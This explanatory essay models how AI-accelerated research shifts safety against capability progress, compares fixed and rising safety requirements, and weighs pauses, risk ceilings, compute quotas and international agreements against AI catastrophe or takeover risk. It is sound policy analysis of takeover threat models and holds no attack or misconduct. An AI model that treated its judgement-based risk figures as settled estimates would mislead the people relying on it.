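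Suppose the newest model cuts the average capability project from ten weeks to five, and the average safety project from ten weeks to eight. Capability research is then twice as fast and safety research 1.25 times as fast, so b/a falls to 62.5 per cent of its previous value. This calculation doesn't require a common unit for safety and capability, because each speed-up compares one kind of research with its own earlier speed. Researchers would still need to know the slope of the requirement curve to tell whether the new ratio is high enough.

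The projects would have to represent all the work that safety needs, including the parts that are hard to check. Organisers could hide faults in some models and count how many the teams find without being told what to look for. They could also test each new method on the next generation of models, to avoid counting methods that soon stop working. The test would also have to count time spent on human review, or it would miss the bottleneck that Anthropic found in its own coding.

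Such experiments would be expensive. For AI research in general, Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper approach of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could ask safety and capability managers separately, and publish how much computing power each kind of research uses for AI agents. The answers would be less reliable than experimental results, but they would describe safety and capability research in the same terms.

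### What an unfavourable ratio would mean

Suppose developers used to gain 0.2 units of safety per unit of capability, and the speed-ups in the example reduce this to 0.125. If the safety requirement rises with capability, they start out just meeting it. If the requirement is a fixed threshold, they start 3 units short and must reach it before capability rises by another 20 units. Over those 20 units, they would have gained 4 units of safety at the old ratio, but now gain only 2.5.

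If safety must clear a fixed threshold, they arrive half a unit short, which may be fatal. An extra half-unit of safety work beforehand would have solved the problem permanently. If they had already met the threshold, the fall in the ratio would do no harm.

Now suppose the requirement rises by 0.15 units for each unit of capability. The developers are again half a unit short after 20 units of capability, but the shortfall keeps growing. An extra half-unit of safety at the start prevents a shortfall only up to that point, which comes after one year if capability grows by 20 units a year. After that, the developers have to raise safety progress from 2.5 to at least 3 units a year and keep it there for as long as capability grows at that speed.

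## What a slowdown buys under each view

Developers without enough safety can also slow capability growth so that safety research can catch up. In the earlier example with three kinds of growth and three requirements, the benefit varies widely. With capability feedback, safety reaches only 2.95 by the time capability reaches 20, short of the fixed threshold of 4.5. Safety grows by 1 unit a year in that case, so a pause of about 19 months adds the missing 1.55 units and closes the gap permanently.

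In the baseline case with the proportional requirement, safety falls short near C = 8.2. A one-year pause adds 1 unit of safety, which moves the failure only to about C = 10.7. The failure comes about 15 months later, and 12 of those months are the pause itself. Developers would have to pause for five years in total to reach C = 20 safely, and for more than fourteen to reach C = 40.

A requirement that rises slowly requires much less pausing. With capability feedback and the logarithmic requirement, the developers reach C = 20 with pauses totalling about five months, and C = 100 with about 20 months.

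The date of a pause can matter as much as its length. With shared feedback, better AI speeds up safety research, so adding 1 unit takes a year at C = 1 but less than seven weeks at C = 8. Developers would then do better to pause late, provided the systems they run in the meantime are not already too dangerous.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested four ways for the US government to slow the country's leading AI companies. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

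- The government could pause improvements in frontier capability and leave all computing power for customers.
- It could reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- It could make companies do their AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
- It could cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors as judges.

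Amodei argued for a slowdown the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei thought it could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that they can get much more safety work done with current models than they could a few years earlier. An extra year or two is most useful if safety methods can mature in that time, so his case is closer to the fixed-threshold view, as was his earlier essay on interpretability. A monthly cap on risk fits the view that the requirement rises with capability, because staying under the same cap takes more knowledge as systems improve.

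### State hazard and step hazard

Gan built a model to test what such rules can achieve. It follows one company through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. This computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up the company's research, so it covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

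Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which Gan measured by the protection it gives, so that each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard. The safety yield is the amount a month of research adds to S.

He divided the danger into two parts, following a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard, h, comes from running a system of a given capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard, k, comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge reduces both:

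hazard per month = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

Adding up this hazard over all the months of the takeoff gives the total hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe:

H = ∫ (hazard per month) dt

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Slowing down raises H by lengthening exposure to a dangerous system, but it can also lower H by giving safety research more time. Suppose a stage of development has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.06. A company that crosses it in six months faces a total hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company takes a year and learns nothing, the total rises to 0.18, or about 16 per cent, because it runs the system for longer. If research during the extra time halves the average hazard, the total falls to 0.09, or about 9 per cent. A slowdown therefore helps only if safety research reduces the hazard enough to outweigh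 the longer exposure.

### How much safety a constant ceiling demands

Suppose the government sets a ceiling, c, on the monthly hazard. Even if the company stops advancing, its state hazard remains, so it needs enough knowledge to bring h(F) down to the ceiling:

required knowledge = ln(h(F) / c)

This is a requirement curve. The ceiling stays the same while h(F) rises with capability, so the knowledge needed to respect it rises too. In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. His formulas give these requirements:

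| Capability, F | State hazard per month without safety knowledge | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 4.05 |

A hazard of 2.82 a month would give people about a 6 per cent chance of surviving a month. It is about 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs 4.05 units of knowledge, or about 5.8 halvings, by the end of the takeoff. If the company is still advancing at full speed then, step hazard doubles the danger and it needs another 0.69 units. So slowing down can lower the requirement a little and give researchers more time to meet it.

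At the usual safety share of 5 per cent of computing power, a month of research adds 0.086 units. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, research goes only about 2.7 times as fast, because some of the research needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the company needs at least 17.2 months to learn enough.

Gan allowed 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months that a rival might need to catch up with a leader that stopped. The research can be finished in that time if it is at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumed. If it were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no plan could satisfy both the ceiling and the deadline.

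The company also has to develop capability in those 30 months. Gan proposes freezing capability for the first year and putting everything into safety research. By the end of that year, the company has four times as much computing power. It can then follow its original development path, a year late, using one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

This plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumed. At 69 per cent, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in his full-speed scenario, but customers get no service until the takeoff ends. If research is as productive as he assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial research also leaves a chance of about 8 per cent, and customers lose only 4.1 per cent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. Gan could not say whether any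 plan would work if research is between 57 and 69 per cent as productive as he assumed.

A monthly ceiling on hazard gives little protection by itself. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly worse than if it went at full speed. Gan's plans do much better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. But if safety research is very unproductive, a company may have to develop slowly for years with its hazard just under the ceiling. In one set of simulations, with research a quarter as productive, a ceiling delayed development by 52 months and raised the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points.

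### Pausing early or late

The value of pausing for a month depends on what researchers learn in it and how dangerous the current system is:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual share, the value of waiting a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Waiting this early protects nearly all of the development that follows, and the system running in the meantime is still fairly safe. The value then falls and turns negative after 15.9 months, because the current system has become more dangerous and less hazard is left to prevent.

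Two things could favour a later pause. Stronger models may raise the safety yield, as Amodei's argument suggests. And if earlier knowledge stops working on stronger systems (transfer loss), knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Gan tested both with a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety.

| Safety yield by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
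|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

An early pause is best unless the yield rises and earlier knowledge loses value (transfer loss). Even then, waiting gains only about 3 points, or about 6 with a slower takeoff of 36 months. If these figures are even roughly right, a government unsure when to pause loses little by pausing early. Transfer loss reduces the benefit far more than bad timing does, by about 15 points whenever the pause happens.

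A ceiling can rule out early start dates for a pause. Under the assumptions in the bottom row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too little of what the company learns during the pause survives to protect the final systems, and after then the company has already broken the ceiling.

Gan also considered what happens if safety research achieves nothing. The minimum shares of computing power then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then moves faster through the levels where running a system is most dangerous. But this benefit holds only if rapid steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. Bostrom lists such a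 build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire.

### If the danger outlasts the takeoff

In Gan's main scenario, the danger stops when the takeoff ends. He relies on the handover argument, that AI at the level of top experts could help align its successors if people still control it. The requirement therefore rises throughout the takeoff and then disappears, which makes the whole problem a fixed threshold with a deadline.

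Gan also ran versions in which the danger continues after the takeoff. He adjusted each rule so that it delayed development by at most a year, and in every version he kept the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development went at full speed. In the version shown here, the final system stays as dangerous as it was at the end of the takeoff, except for the danger that further safety research removes.

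| Rule | Fall in risk if danger ends with the takeoff | Fall in risk if danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 points | 64.3 points |
| Pause, with freed computing power for safety | 54.8 points | 55.5 points |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 12.3 points | 11.8 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 points | 52.3 points |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 points | 29.8 points |

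The pauses achieve about as much as before. The ceiling and the rule about older models do far better, because they delay development mainly towards the end. What researchers learn at that stage protects people throughout the dangerous period that follows. The case for slowing down late is therefore stronger if the danger continues.

This is still a mild version of continuing danger, because capability stops rising when the takeoff ends. Safety research keeps removing 8.3 per cent of the hazard every month, so the danger fades. Suppose the hazard at the end of the takeoff is 1 per cent a month. If capability then stays constant, the chance of a later catastrophe is about 11 per cent. If capability instead keeps growing and raises the hazard by 5 per cent a month before research reduces it, the chance is about 23 per cent.

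If capability growth pushes the hazard up by 15 per cent a month, research can't keep up and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A one-year pause would cut the hazard by almost two-thirds, but it would be back at 1 per cent about 19 months after development resumed. When the requirement rises this steeply, a pause only delays the catastrophe unless developers use it to make safety research faster or capability growth slower.

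Gan's figures are also only as reliable as his inputs. He took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 12-month delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he stresses that they are judgements, not estimates. He based the safety yield on another of the group's judgements, that outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. He assumed that a year's pause would have the same effect.

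Others expect much less danger. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. His cut-off stays at 57 per cent when he starts from 5 per cent, but only because he also tightens the ceiling to 0.0018 a month. If the government kept the original ceiling, his formulas imply that the company would need about 0.75 units of knowledge instead of 4.05.

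### How long waiting is worth it

Delay also harms people who would benefit from safe AI. Bostrom weighed this harm in a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. As Carlsmith summarises the argument, safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve their lives, and some of them die in every year of delay. They gain from waiting only while it reduces the risk from superintelligence faster than they die of other causes, and this is roughly true even if the risk starts at 99 per cent. Bostrom concluded that once developers have built the most advanced systems they can make safe, a delay of a few years might be worthwhile, but a delay of a decade or more generally would not be.

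Carlsmith put the background risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year. He thought people should also give a lot of weight to future generations, for whom the relevant risk of delay is that some other disaster ends civilisation first, which he put at about 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose superintelligence would now carry a 20 per cent risk, and each year of safety research halves it. The first four years reduce the risk by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, and the fifth by about 0.6. If people should wait as long as each year's reduction is larger than the yearly risk of delay, they should wait four years using the first figure and seven using the second.

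Under this reasoning, developers should go ahead once further waiting brings too little benefit, even if the remaining risk is high, so there is no fixed safety level they must reach. But like the fixed threshold, this reasoning in its simple form assumes that people make one decisive launch and the danger from AI is then over. Gan notes that Bostrom also considered a version with several phases, in which a later pause can be worth more.

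Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress before the race resumes. He wants restraints that apply again at each new level of capability, without assuming that anyone solves the problem once and for all. This fits the view that the safety requirement rises with capability. But he also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before each step, because waiting has its own risks. For example, AI might make it easier to engineer a pandemic during the delay. Developers should therefore weigh the costs and benefits of waiting again at every level.

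In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the danger to return. Even if the first AI to match the best humans at everything is aligned well enough to avoid disaster, a stronger successor might not be. Some of the dangers they list would remain even if every system were aligned, such as a dictator using AI to seize power, or a country starting a war to stop a rival from getting it. Reducing these dangers takes laws, public debate and agreements between governments, all of which are slow, so they think extra time is valuable even if technical safety research keeps pace with capability.

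### If rivals catch up

The main objection to slowing down is that a company or country that does so may lose its lead. Its rivals would then build the dangerous systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would be working on it, but automated research might speed it up.

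One reply is that rivals may not want to race. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its competitor gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too. But if it expects its competitor to hold back, rushing raises the risk of its own people dying from 10 to 50 per cent. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The reply fails if one of them doesn't believe in the danger.

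Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that winning a race may gain a country less than it seems. The winner might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and the rivals could prevent this by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent will race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to do the same. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it is less useful to a country whose rival has already started one.

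A lead may also last longer than it appears. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. In Gan's model, the follower makes about four-fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

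The usefulness of such a lead depends on the requirement. Under a fixed threshold, the leader could use its lead to meet the standard once and then share what it learned, so that its rivals could build safe systems too. Under a rising requirement, the leader uses up its lead meeting the standard at one level of capability and has none left for the next.

A country that slows down alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's simulations with a racing follower, a domestic risk ceiling and a requirement that the leader's companies use older models for research each lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance worldwide. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up by building very capable systems of its own.

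Countries could avoid this by pausing together, but each would have to be sure it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan found that this gets harder as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to reach it at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Eventually, monitoring the follower closely enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

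| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matching safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much as in the basic example | 31.8 months |

These dates depend on guesses about how much each country values cooperation, and if monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumed, the basic agreement can't start. Even the longest of them is much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, another AI Futures Project proposal. In that plan, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

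An agreement that has to last through several stages also needs a way to approve each new step. Carlsmith points out that inspectors could hardly judge whether a country's next system was safe without seeing how it worked, and the country would expect them to pass its secrets to its rivals. Leaked methods could also help secret projects elsewhere, which would shorten the time gained by the pause. Countries might accept this exposure once to clear a fixed threshold, but they would have to accept it at every stage if the requirement keeps rising.
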